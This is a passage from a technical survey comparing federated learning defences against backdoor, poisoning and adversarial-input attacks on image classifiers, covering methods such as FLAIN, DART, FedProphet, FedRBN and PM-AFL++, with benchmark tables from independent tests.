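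The server keeps reversing weights until accuracy falls by the tolerance, which Ding and colleagues set at up to 3.5 percentage points, so a model with no backdoor loses as much accuracy as one with a backdoor. The published procedure also returns the first version that reaches the tolerance rather than the last one within it, so the loss can be larger than the operator intended if a single increase in the threshold affects many neurons.

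Both pruning and FLAIN can harm clients with rare data. Suppose a neuron responds only to scans from an old machine at one hospital. If the server's clean images include no such scans, the neuron looks dormant. Pruning would delete what the model learned from these scans, and FLAIN would turn it into evidence for the wrong answer. The server's accuracy test would not detect either loss.

### Flipping compared with pruning

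Ding and colleagues compared both methods on the same layer, with ten clients, four of them malicious. When data was evenly split, every malicious client used the whole trigger. When data was unequal (α = 0.5), each used only part of it. The ranges cover three target classes on CIFAR-10:

| | No defence | Pruning | FLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, even split | 97% | 15–84% | 0–0.3% |
| Accuracy, even split | 84–86% | 81–85% | 83–85% |
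| Attack success, α = 0.5 | 92–97% | 79–92% | 1.7–1.9% |
| Accuracy, α = 0.5 | 78–80% | 72–75% | 75–78% |

Pruning was nearly useless on the unequal split, and it reduced accuracy more than FLAIN did. On handwritten digits, the two methods performed about equally well. In one digit test, both removed the backdoor completely, and pruning kept slightly more accuracy.

The proportion of malicious clients affected FLAIN much less than it affects a robust aggregation rule, because FLAIN does not compare clients with one another. On CIFAR-10, FLAIN kept the attack's success rate near zero even when half of the 20 clients were malicious. It did slightly worse when the attackers poisoned less of their data. When they poisoned 20%, the attack's success rate was 3.1% and accuracy fell by five points, while at 60% the success rate was 1.0% and accuracy fell by less than one point.

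An operator without clean data can ask the clients for help. Ding and colleagues describe a federated version of pruning in which each client ranks the neurons by their activity on its own data, and the server combines the rankings to decide which neurons to remove. However, malicious clients can submit false rankings. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) also avoids the need for a large clean dataset. The server combines the parameters of generator networks into a shared representation of suspicious patterns, which the model then unlearns.

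Rebuilding the model from saved history, as FedRecover does, is more demanding. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) estimates clients' past updates from stored models and collects exact updates from them in some rounds, so the clients must also take part again.

### Checking inputs when the server cannot read updates

The last opportunity to stop a backdoor is when someone uses the model. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) defends at this point because encryption prevents the server from inspecting individual updates. The method leaves the backdoor in the model and tries to recognise the inputs that activate it.

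Like FLAIN, this check relies on dormant neurons, which are barely active on clean data. The defender runs a small clean dataset through the global model, records how active these neurons are and sets a threshold for each class. When the model is in use, the check rejects a prediction if the neurons' activity exceeds the threshold. In a test where the backdoor worked 99% of the time and ordinary accuracy was 90%, the check detected every poisoned image.

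Whoever uses the model, often a client, has to run the check on every input, and anyone who skips it remains exposed to the backdoor. The check adds no work to training. Each prediction already produces the neurons' signals, so the check mainly adds a comparison with the thresholds.

The check leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it lowers useful accuracy whenever it rejects a clean input that the model would have classified correctly. A 100% detection rate does not show how often this happens, because a check that rejected every input would also achieve it. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger and the check wrongly rejects 1% of clean inputs, it raises about 100 false alarms for every real attack. The operator also has to decide what happens after a rejection. A photo app can leave an image unlabelled, but a car must still either brake or keep moving when the check rejects its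 reading of a stop sign.

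## Light add-ons compared with robust training on the clients

Mixing, clipping and filtering defend against malicious clients but not against corrupted or adversarial inputs. Handling those inputs requires robust training, which normally runs on the clients. A lighter alternative leaves the clients unchanged and does the extra training on the server.

### Why robust training is heavy

Clients prepare a model for common corruptions by training it on distorted copies of their images. AugMix, a widely used method, builds three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours. It blends the three results with random weights, then blends in the original image so that the content stays recognisable. In FedAugMix, each client makes two such copies of every image and trains the model to give similar answers for the original and both copies, so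 the network processes three images instead of one.

Bekdache and Shanbhag measured the cost on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for edge devices with 8 GB of memory. They trained ResNet-18 on batches of 64 small images and compared each method with FedAvg:

| Method | Operations | Memory | Time | Energy | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× | 0.39 |
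| FedProx | 1.0× | 1.3× | 1.1× | 1.1× | 0.41 |
| FedAFA | 2.0× | 1.7× | 1.9× | 1.9× | 0.75 |
| FedAugMix | 3.0× | 2.6× | 2.6× | 2.9× | 1.02 |
| FedPrime | 3.0× | 2.6× | 21.5× | 5.7× | 8.28 |

FedProx adds a penalty to FedAvg that keeps each client's model close to the global model. This helps when clients' data differs, but FedProx is not a robust training method. FedAFA and FedPrime are client-side versions of two other augmentation methods, AFA and PRIME.

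A client with 500 images needs about 3 seconds for one pass with FedAvg, 8 seconds with FedAugMix and 65 seconds with FedPrime. FedPrime takes far longer than expected from its operation count. The Jetson drew about 3.7 watts with FedAvg but only 1 watt with FedPrime, so its processor probably spent much of the FedPrime run waiting for the distorted images.

Memory is the hardest requirement to avoid. An operator can save time and energy by training for fewer rounds, but a device without enough memory for the larger batch can't take part.

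Adversarial training is usually heavier still, because the client has to search for the most harmful change to each image:

min_w max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(x + δ, y; w)

Here x is the image, y its label, ℓ the error and w the model's parameters. The inner maximisation finds the change δ that increases the error most, and the outer minimisation trains the model to withstand it. The limit ε is often 8/255, so a pixel with brightness 100 can end up between 92 and 108.

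The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the error, shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats, keeping each pixel within the permitted range. Each step takes a full forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps, the client makes ten passes to find the altered image and one more to train on it, compared with one pass in ordinary training.

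Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Federated Robustness Propagation* that robust training takes 3 to 10 times as much total computation as ordinary training. Their operation counts for a seven-step search imply a factor of about eight.

### DART: robust training on the server

DART moves training for robustness to common corruptions to the server. It runs after aggregation and works only on the combined model, so clients keep their training code and the operator can keep secure aggregation. The server can't use the clients' images, so it trains on public images, which need no labels and don't have to show the same kinds of objects as the clients' images.

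In the main experiments, 100 clients held CIFAR-10 images and the server held images from CIFAR-100. Ten clients trained in each of 1,000 rounds, and the server ran DART every 200 rounds:

1. It makes two copies of the global model. One, the teacher, stays fixed, and the other, the student, continues training.
2. For each public image, it creates two distorted versions with AugMix.
3. It trains the student to agree with the teacher on the original image and to give similar answers on all three versions.
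4. It stops when the error on a held-out set of public images no longer improves, or after 200 passes through the training images.
5. It sends the best student to the clients as the new global model.

The student minimises

L = L_d + 10 · L_c

L_d = KL(p_t ‖ p_s)

L_c = JS(p_s, p_s1, p_s2)

The vectors p_t and p_s hold the class probabilities that the teacher and student assign to the original image, and p_s1 and p_s2 are the student's probabilities for the two distorted versions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of the three sets from their mean. L_d is the distillation loss and L_c is the consistency loss.

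Suppose the public image shows a sunflower, which is not one of the clients' classes. The teacher assigns it a 60% chance of being a bird and a 40% chance of being a frog. The student makes the same prediction for the original and one distorted version, but predicts 30% bird and 70% frog for a second distorted version. The distillation loss is zero, the consistency loss is about 0.04 and the total is about 0.4. Training then pushes the student's three predictions closer together. The image can show neither animal because the server only needs the model's prediction to stay the same when the image is distorted.

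DART needs both its consistency loss and its distillation loss. In a test with FedAvg, DART raised accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93.6% to 92.1%. It barely changed the model when the consistency loss was removed. Without the distillation loss, accuracy fell below 20% on both kinds of image, because a model can be perfectly consistent by giving every image the same answer.

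### How much depends on the public images

Bekdache and Shanbhag prove a limit on how much ordinary accuracy DART can cost:

student's error ≤ teacher's error + θ(γ) + (2/γ) · √(δ/2) + D/2

In this formula, δ is the average KL divergence between teacher and student on the public images, and D measures how much the public images differ from the clients' images. γ is any number between 0 and 1, and θ(γ) is the share of public images on which the teacher's two highest probabilities differ by γ or less.

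The bound is too loose to reassure an operator. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the third term alone allows the error to rise by 28 percentage points. The bound also covers only ordinary accuracy, so the evidence that DART improves robustness comes from experiments.

The choice of public dataset made little difference in those experiments. With 50,000 images, accuracy on corrupted images was 80.7% using CIFAR-100 and 80.9% using Tiny ImageNet, a more varied collection. Halving the number of images lowered accuracy by about half a point. But both datasets consist of everyday photographs, as does CIFAR-10. A hospital consortium would need to test whether such photographs also help a model for medical scans.

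Artificial images worked less well. In two tests with images from BigGAN, an image generator, DART raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.9 and 4.8 points but lowered accuracy on uncorrupted images by more than three points each time.

### What DART costs the server

In a graph in the DART paper's appendix, DART's total training time stays below that of the client-side methods, because the server is fast and can work in parallel.

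Each round, ten clients train on 500 images each, so they process 5 million images over 1,000 rounds. One DART pass over 50,000 public images trains the student on 150,000 versions of them and runs the teacher on the originals. That takes as much computation as training on about 167,000 images, which the clients together process in about 33 rounds.

DART runs five times. At ten passes per run, the server would do about 1.7 times as much computation as all the clients combined, and at the maximum of 200 passes, it would do 33 times as much. FedAugMix adds twice the clients' normal computation, so DART uses less overall only if its runs average fewer than 12 passes. DART's main advantage is therefore that its computation runs on the operator's machines rather than the clients'.

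The operator can also run DART less often. In a smaller test with four clients and 200 rounds, running it once at the end gave 82.0% accuracy on corrupted images, and running it every 25 rounds gave 83.4%.

### DART against robust training when clients have similar data

The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 19 types of corruption such as noise, blur, frost and compression.

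| Method | α = 100 | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.3% / 70.5% | 87.8% / 65.6% | 49.0% / 37.1% |
| FedAvg with DART | 89.2% / 77.4% | 83.2% / 68.4% | 43.0% / 32.9% |
| FedProx | 91.4% / 72.7% | 88.9% / 70.2% | 68.0% / 56.7% |
| FedProx with DART | 90.2% / 79.0% | 87.1% / 73.9% | 66.9% / 58.7% |
| FedAFA | 89.9% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 75.6% | 48.3% / 41.5% |
| FedAugMix | 89.3% / 82.5% | 84.6% / 76.6% | 44.2% / 37.5% |
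| FedPrime | 86.6% / 82.9% | 79.6% / 74.5% | 30.3% / 28.0% |

When clients had nearly the same mix of classes (α = 100), DART raised FedAvg's accuracy on corrupted images by 6.9 points and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 1.1 points. Robust training on the clients raised accuracy on corrupted images by 10 to 12 points. DART therefore gave between half and two thirds of that improvement without adding work for the clients.

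The improvement depended on the type of corruption. DART raised accuracy from 47.8% to 64.0% under Gaussian noise and from 71.6% to 82.5% under zoom blur. On brightened images, which the model already handled well, accuracy fell slightly. DART helped less on CIFAR-10-C̄, a benchmark with a different set of corruptions. There it raised FedAvg's accuracy from 69.0% to 72.8%, while the client-side methods reached 75.5–76.9%.

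DART does better than FedAugMix when clients have little time to train. In a test with ten clients and a limit of about 1,000 seconds each, FedAvg completed 83 rounds and FedAugMix only 27. Accuracy on corrupted images was 75.9% for FedAvg with DART, 71.3% for FedAvg alone and 66.0% for FedAugMix, which had not finished training. With more than about 2,200 seconds or 25 kilojoules per client, FedAugMix overtook DART, so it gives operators a more robust model if their clients can train to the end.

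### When clients' data differs

At α = 1, DART already hurts FedAvg more than it helps, gaining 2.8 points on corrupted images but losing 4.6 on ordinary ones. FedAugMix gained 11 points on corrupted images and lost 3.2 on ordinary ones.

At α = 0.1, DART lowered both of FedAvg's accuracies. On CIFAR-10-C̄, it reduced FedAvg's accuracy from 36.0% to 31.2%. It also reduced the accuracy of two other FedAvg variants, FedNova (from 43.8% to 38.5%) and FedDyn (from 31.0% to 21.3%), while FedProx stayed at about 53%. The FedAvg results varied by 12 to 14 points between runs, so its drop could be due to chance, but three of the four methods did worse with DART. One likely reason is that the teacher is a poor model in this case, and DART trains the student to repeat the teacher's mistakes more consistently.

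Bekdache and Shanbhag point out that FedProx with DART beats every client-side robust method on heterogeneous data. This is true at α = 0.1, but the advantage comes from FedProx, which scored 56.7% on CIFAR-10-C without DART, while the best client-side robust method scored 41.5%. DART added only two points. Bekdache and Shanbhag did not test FedProx combined with robust training on the clients, which would be the fair comparison.

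An operator with very uneven data should therefore fix the disagreement between clients first. Doing this with FedProx requires a change to the clients' training code and 30% more memory, but it burdens the clients much less than FedAugMix does.

### Adversarial inputs need stronger training

DART trains a model on random distortions, which does not usually protect it against adversarial inputs.

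Federated learning makes adversarial inputs easier to compute because every client receives a copy of the model. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who joins as an ordinary client, trains normally, uses its copy to create adversarial images offline and then sends them to other clients. One attacker is enough, however many clients there are, and the server has no malicious update to detect.

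If clients adapt the model to their own data, the attacker's copy differs from the victim's. Xiong and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between the two models' errors on the same adversarial image. The bound grows as the two clients' mixes of classes become less alike, so an attack should transfer best to clients whose data resembles the attacker's.

They regard adversarial training as the only effective defence so far, although it takes a lot of computation and works only against the kinds of attack that clients train on. They propose a lighter method based on matrix decomposition, but describe efficient defence on the clients as an open problem.

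In federated adversarial training, each client searches for adversarial perturbations of its own images and sends an ordinary update, which the server averages. The simplest way to reduce the computation is to shorten the search. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, uses the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε and so needs only one extra pass. However, models trained with longer searches usually withstand strong attacks better.

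### FedProphet: training the model in stages

Adversarial training also tends to need a larger model, because the network has to classify both ordinary and altered images. In *FedProphet*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a network needing five times as much memory raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.6% to 79.7% on ordinary images and from 54.3% to 56.8% under attack. A device without enough memory can move parts of the model to and from storage, but it has to repeat these transfers at every step of the adversarial search.

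FedProphet splits the network into modules and trains them one after another, so that a client never has to train the whole model at once:

1. The server divides the model into modules that fit the memory of the weakest clients.
2. Clients train the first module with a temporary output layer attached, using adversarial images.
3. Once that module stops improving, the server freezes it. Clients then train the next module on its output, which they also alter adversarially.
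4. Clients with spare memory and computing power train several modules together.
5. The server averages each module over the clients that trained it.

A small change to the image could grow as it passes from one module to the next. FedProphet therefore adds a penalty on the size of each module's output, which limits how far an attack can shift that output. The server also adjusts the size of the adversarial changes between modules by comparing the model's accuracy with and without an attack.

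The experiments used 100 clients, ten per round, with most of each client's data drawn from about a fifth of the classes. VGG16, the network for CIFAR-10, needed 302 MB to train, and ResNet-34, the network for a set of larger photographs called Caltech-256, needed 1,130 MB. FedProphet divided each into seven modules and cut the memory requirement by 80%. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images, followed by accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack:

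| Method | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole large model | 79.7% / 56.8% | 46.6% / 19.8% |
| Whole small model | 66.6% / 54.3% | 25.6% / 13.5% |
| Each client trains a slice of the large model (FedRolex) | 67.1% / 54.1% | 30.2% / 11.8% |
| FedProphet | 77.8% / 59.2% | 45.0% / 19.7% |

FedProphet nearly matched the whole large model on ordinary images and did slightly better under attack on CIFAR-10. But its accuracy under attack on Caltech-256 fell to 14.9% when weak devices were more common.

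FedProphet trained 1.9 to 2.4 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 to 10.8 times as fast on Caltech-256 as clients that had to move a model too large for their memory to and from storage. In the best case, training took about 10 hours instead of four and a half days. FedProphet allowed up to 500 rounds for each of its seven modules, compared with 500 for the whole model, so devices with enough memory would gain much less.

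### Passing robustness from strong devices to weak ones

In many systems, only a few clients have the resources for adversarial training, and plain averaging passes on only part of their robustness to the other clients. Hong and colleagues attribute much of this loss to batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales signals using their mean and variance. Adversarial images produce different means and variances from ordinary ones, and clients that never see adversarial images can't measure those values.

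FedRBN estimates the adversarial statistics that weak clients lack. Strong clients keep separate statistics for ordinary and adversarial images and send both to the server. For each weak client, the server averages the strong clients' adversarial statistics, giving most weight to clients whose ordinary statistics resemble the weak client's, since their data is probably similar.

The weak client then trains on its ordinary images with the loss

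(1 − λ) · ℓ(ordinary statistics) + λ · ℓ(adversarial statistics)

The second term trains the shared parameters to work with the borrowed statistics, which stay fixed. With λ = 0.5, each image goes through the network twice, so a weak client does twice its normal computation. With λ = 0, the client trains as usual and uses the borrowed statistics only for predictions.

Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN on five sources of digit images and on DomainNet, which contains images in six styles, such as photographs and sketches. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images, then under a seven-step PGD attack. The last column compares the total computation with that of adversarial training on every client.

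| Clients that train adversarially | Method | Digits | DomainNet | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Plain averaging | 86.1% / 58.3% | 47.4% / 24.6% | 100% |
| All | FedRBN | 84.9% / 62.0% | 61.6% / 35.7% | 100% |
| 20% | Plain averaging | 84.6% / 42.6% | 57.8% / 15.4% | 30% |
| 20% | FedRBN, λ = 0 | 83.5% / 51.0% | 62.5% / 21.4% | 30% |
| 20% | FedRBN, λ = 0.5 | 87.3% / 55.8% | 62.5% / 28.1% | 40% |

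On digits, FedRBN with a fifth of the clients training adversarially came within three points of plain averaging with all of them doing so, and on DomainNet it did better. Even with λ = 0, which adds no training work for weak clients, FedRBN recovered about half of the lost robustness on digits.

FedRBN did much worse when Tang and colleagues tested it. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under a PGD attack was 42.9%, compared with 56.8% when every client trained adversarially. On Caltech-256, its accuracy under PGD was 3.1%, and it fell to zero under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 78.4%, compared with 46.6% for the adversarially trained model, which suggests that the clients had learned an ordinary model with almost no robustness.

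Tang and colleagues attribute this to the large share of clients that lacked the resources for adversarial training. The type of heterogeneity may also matter. Hong and colleagues designed FedRBN for clients whose images look different, while Tang and colleagues gave clients different mixes of classes. An operator should therefore check which kind of difference dominates before relying on FedRBN.

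The method also creates a privacy risk, because batch-normalisation statistics can reveal information about a client's data. The server compares these statistics client by client, so it can't receive them through ordinary secure aggregation. Hong and colleagues suggested adding noise for differential privacy but did not test this.

### PM-AFL++: learning from a robust teacher

Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Adversarial Federated Learning for Robust Edge Intelligence*, give every client a large model that someone has already made robust. In their method, PM-AFL++, the client trains a much smaller model to copy this teacher's answers, and only the small model goes to the server. The training loss has three parts:

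- The small model should agree with the teacher on ordinary images and on blends of two images.
- Its answers on adversarial versions of these images should match the teacher's answers on the ordinary versions.
- Its output for an adversarial image should stay close to the global model's output for the ordinary one, which limits drift between clients.

The client still has to search for adversarial images, so PM-AFL++ keeps the most expensive part of adversarial training. It saves by using a smaller model. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1:

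| Method | Parameters sent per round | Ordinary images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 11.7 million | 63.6% | 0% |
| Federated PGD training | 11.7 million | 28.8% | 17.2% |
| Copying the teacher on ordinary images only | 0.3 million | 56.8% | 3.2% |
| PM-AFL++ | 0.3 million | 47.9% | 20.2% |

The client can't skip the search, as the third row shows. A model that copies a robust teacher on ordinary images learns much of the teacher's accuracy but almost none of its robustness.

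PM-AFL++ also needed 150 rounds instead of 200, so each client sent about 49 times fewer parameters in total. Most of this reduction comes from the choice of model, because the adversarial-training baselines used ResNet-18 and PM-AFL++ used a small network. Qiao and colleagues did not report results for those baselines with the small network.

They say the teacher adds no communication because it stays on the client. Each client must still obtain it first. The CIFAR-10 teacher, a WideResNet-34-10, has about 46 million parameters, roughly as many as a client uploads over all 150 rounds. The client can store the teacher's outputs for its own images, but it must run the teacher again for new blends of images.

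The larger problem is that PM-AFL++ assumes a robust model for the task already exists to act as the teacher. A client that can run the teacher could use it directly, without federated learning. PM-AFL++ makes most sense when the finished model has to be small, or when the clients' data contains something the teacher has not learned.

### Which schemes are plug-ins

| Scheme | Extra computation for clients | Other changes |
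|---|---|---|
| DART | None | Server retrains the global model on public images |
| FedAugMix, FedAFA, FedPrime | Two to three times the operations | Client training code |
| Federated adversarial training | About eight times the computation with a seven-step search | Client training code |
| PM-AFL++ | Adversarial search on a small model | Client training code; a robust teacher on every client |
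| FedRBN | None or double for weak clients; full search for strong ones | Client code, messages and averaging; requires batch normalisation |
| FedProphet | Adversarial search, one or more modules at a time | Model structure, client code, messages, averaging and schedule |

DART is the only full plug-in of these methods, and it defends only against common corruptions. FedAugMix and federated adversarial training are less modular because, although they work with any server, the operator must change every client. FedProphet redesigns the whole training process. FedRBN with λ = 0 comes closest to a plug-in for adversarial inputs, since weak clients train almost as before, but strong clients must still do the full computation for adversarial training.

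Robust training can also conflict with defences against malicious clients. Hong and colleagues suggest that FedRBN can be combined with any robust aggregation rule, but they did not test this. If only a fifth of the clients train adversarially, their updates may differ from the rest, and a filter such as MultiKrum could remove the clients that supply the robustness. *Lorica* (2025), which fine-tunes models for each client's robustness needs, notes that most federated adversarial training assumes all clients are honest. DART avoids the filtering problem because it runs after aggregation. However, its teacher is the aggregated model, and Bekdache and Shanbhag did not test whether a backdoor in that model survives DART.

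## How add-on defences fare in independent tests and against informed attackers

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the defence, who also chose the datasets, attacks and rival methods. Other researchers sometimes get very different results. FedRBN, for example, had almost no robustness on Caltech-256 when Tang and colleagues tested it.

### A benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They varied whether clients held similar or unequal data (α = 0.5) and whether clients trained briefly or for longer between reports, which gave 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks are untargeted and seven are targeted, mostly backdoors.

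The table averages over all these conditions. The accuracy columns cover the untargeted attacks, and the success columns cover the targeted ones.

| Defence | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
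| CRFL | 68.9% | 51.4% | 76.0% | 63.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

(Centred clipping limits how far each update may lie from the previous round's combined update. DnC is a spectral filter that examines a random sample of the parameters.)

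Norm clipping did well against untargeted attacks for a module that needs so little computation. On digit classification, only FLTrust and DnC beat it. But it barely reduced the success of targeted attacks, possibly because of the clipping limit. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues could stop a backdoor only with a tightly chosen limit, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept each defence as close as possible to its published settings. CRFL, another add-on designed against backdoors, did no better.

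Bucketing did worse than the plain average in all four columns, which seems to contradict the gains that Karimireddy and colleagues reported. The number of attackers probably explains the difference. Bucketing followed by Krum works only if 2f + 2 < n/s, where f is the number of attackers, n is the number of clients and s is the bucket size. In the tests with longer local training, four of the 20 clients were malicious, so even buckets of two miss the condition, because both sides equal 10. In the other tests, apparently 24 of 50 clients were malicious, one more than Krum tolerates even without bucketing. The benchmark therefore tests bucketing only against more attackers than the condition allows.

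FLTrust had the best accuracy under untargeted attacks on both datasets. It averaged around 80% on unequal data, while the runners-up averaged about 66%. But its server held clean data with the same distribution as the clients' data.

Zhang and colleagues also raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% on digit classification. Accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35 points with Krum and 20 with FLAME, but by about one point with FLTrust and DnC. DnC took 735 times as long to run as averaging, although that is still a matter of seconds per round for a small network.

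These rankings are based on averages, but an attacker picks one attack. A defence that stops seven attacks and fails against the eighth can outrank one that holds up moderately well against all eight. Averaging also affects how attacks rank. On CIFAR-10, random noise looks much more damaging than A Little Is Enough, with average accuracy of 50.3% compared with 70.1%, but much of that damage came from defences that have no robust statistics to limit the effect of large disturbances. Zhang and colleagues also note that the standard formula for A Little Is Enough made its shifts too small on CIFAR-10, so a better-tuned version could do more harm.

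### How test conditions flatter a defence

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six common faults in the experiments. They then measured the effect of each fault on up to three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. They made 20% of the clients malicious, except when they were studying the number of attackers.

| Fault | Share of papers | What changed in the new tests |
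|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | 30% use handwritten digits | Under the Trim attack, the trimmed mean lost less than one point on digits and about 50 on CIFAR-10 |
| Similar data for all clients | About 50% | The trimmed mean's accuracy under attack on clothing images fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more unequal |
| Slow training algorithm | About 40% | An attack cut accuracy on digits from 96% to 81% with slow training, but only from 98% to 96% with fast training |
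| Small systems only | 76% | With few attackers among 342,477 users, an attack had no effect on the plain average |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | An attack designed for FLDetector often escaped it completely |
| Overall accuracy only | 96% | A model with 48% overall accuracy averaged only 27% across classes |

Slow training makes attacks look more damaging than they are, because the attacker has 2,000 rounds to act instead of 50. It can also make a defence look more useful. FedRecover repaired the digit model almost completely, but with fast training there was little to repair. On FEMNIST, a set of characters handwritten by thousands of people, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy when clients supplied real updates in a fifth of the rounds. Retraining from scratch with only honest clients, for the same number of rounds, reached about 80%. In one digit experiment, FedRecover had to store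 about 200 GB of old updates.

How researchers divide the data among clients matters as much as how unequal they make the split. One popular method sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class. Clients within a group then have nearly identical data, so their honest updates stay close together. Under the Trim attack, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy on clothing images with the most unequal grouped split, but 59% with the most unequal Dirichlet split, although accuracy without an attack was about the same (84% and 86%). The main FoundationFL tests on digits and clothing used the grouped split, so their results could overstate how well the defence works when each client has a different mix of classes.

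FLDetector's results depended heavily on the dataset. It classified every client correctly on images of digits and clothing, even after Khan and colleagues slightly changed the images or labels. On FEMNIST it missed every malicious client, because differences in handwriting already make honest clients' updates vary so much.

With FedAvg, the attack designed for FLDetector escaped detection entirely on the digit, clothing and FEMNIST datasets at every tested share of malicious clients. With the slower algorithm, FLDetector caught more of the attackers on clothing images but also removed honest clients. When 20% of clients were malicious, it missed 30% of them and wrongly flagged 62% of the honest ones, so an operator would have been better off without it.

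Average accuracy can also hide which classes or clients an attack harms most. Khan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 data in which one class had ten times as many examples as any other. Under attack, accuracy on the common class fell from 86% to 64%, while the average across all ten classes fell from 52% to 27%. On FEMNIST, overall accuracy with the trimmed mean fell from 82% to 66% under attack, and most clients had accuracy below 66%. A hospital with unusual patients needs to know how accurate the model is for them, but only 4% of the surveyed papers reported results for individual clients.

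### What newer attacks did to existing defences

Three newer attack papers tested many of the same defences.

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) studied malicious clients that never communicate with one another and know nothing about the server's defence. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack seriously damaged nearly every defence except FLTrust. On digits, the simpler rules held up better than the elaborate ones. The median, trimmed mean and MultiKrum lost 12 to 15 points of accuracy, while FLAME, SignGuard (which filters updates by their length and signs) and a method that clips updates and then clusters them each lost about 80. Several of these filters failed even when only 5% of clients were malicious.

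In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) strengthened four existing attacks and tested them on nine aggregation rules, including the plain average. With 20% of clients malicious, the strengthened versions more than doubled the model's error rate on average. With 10% malicious, they still raised it by 14 percentage points on clothing images. But against the plain average, the strengthened version of sign flipping produced an error rate of 67% on clothing images, lower than the 94% produced by the ordinary version.

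In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues tested 13 rules in larger simulated systems of 1,000 to 3,400 clients, with 10% taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10, only FLAME and RoseAgg, a rule that gives suspicious updates less weight, stayed close to normal accuracy. Seven of the others fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. Zhao and colleagues say only that the attacker controls less than half of the clients, so an operator cannot tell how many compromised devices it would take to do this damage.

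The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the three studies. For Guo and colleagues' study, it gives the lowest accuracy across the four strengthened attacks, using the results for clients with similar data.

| Defence | Mouri and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Median | 56% | 20% | 16% |
| Trimmed mean | 29% | 31% | 10% |
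| MultiKrum | 60% | 8% | 54% |
| FLTrust | 71% | 11% | Not tested |
| DnC | Not tested | 46% | 15% |
| FLAME | 17% | 13% | 82% |

The columns can't be compared with each other because the studies used different networks and numbers of clients. Guo and colleagues' model reached only 45–56% accuracy without an attack, so DnC's 46% was nearly normal. A different defence performed best in each column, and each of these defences either failed badly in another study or wasn't tested in it. FLTrust, the strongest defence in the benchmark, did no better than random guessing in the second column.

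The add-ons that researchers tested fared no better. FLDetector fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in tests by both Guo and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. The benchmark included bucketing, norm clipping, centred clipping and CRFL, and Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector and FedRecover, but none of these five studies tested NNM, ARC, FoundationFL, GAS, AlignIns, FL-WBC or FLAIN. The evidence for these modules still comes mostly from their designers, and FoundationFL's own "adaptive" tests used attacks that predate it.

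NNM may be vulnerable because it uses distances to decide which updates to mix, and Guo and colleagues found that their malicious updates had distance scores close to those of honest updates throughout training. FLAIN's performance is harder to predict because it never compares clients with one another. It is designed to stop backdoors, while the attacks in all three papers aim to reduce accuracy in general.

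### When the plain average is the better choice

Peng and colleagues proved that plain averaging can beat robust rules when malicious clients only mislabel their data and the data differs enough between clients. Their original proof assumed that clients send exact gradients. They have since extended it to clients that train on random samples and send momentum, which is closer to real training.

The reason follows from a short calculation. Let g be the average of the honest updates, and suppose that f of the n clients have mislabelled data. The honest updates' deviations from g cancel out, so only the f mislabelled updates can shift the overall average. If each of them lies within a distance A of g, the shift is at most

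f · A / n

A robust rule may discard honest clients with rare data, so its worst-case error grows with ξ, the largest distance between an honest client's update and g. When clients' data is very unequal, ξ is large, and so is the worst-case error, even if the attack is weak.

In the earlier example of 21 honest clients, eleven send −1 and ten send +1, so the honest average is about −0.05. If two more clients with mislabelled data each send −2, the plain average becomes −0.22, an error of 0.17, while the median is −1, an error of 0.95. If those two clients could each send −1,000 instead, the average would be −87 and the median would still be −1.

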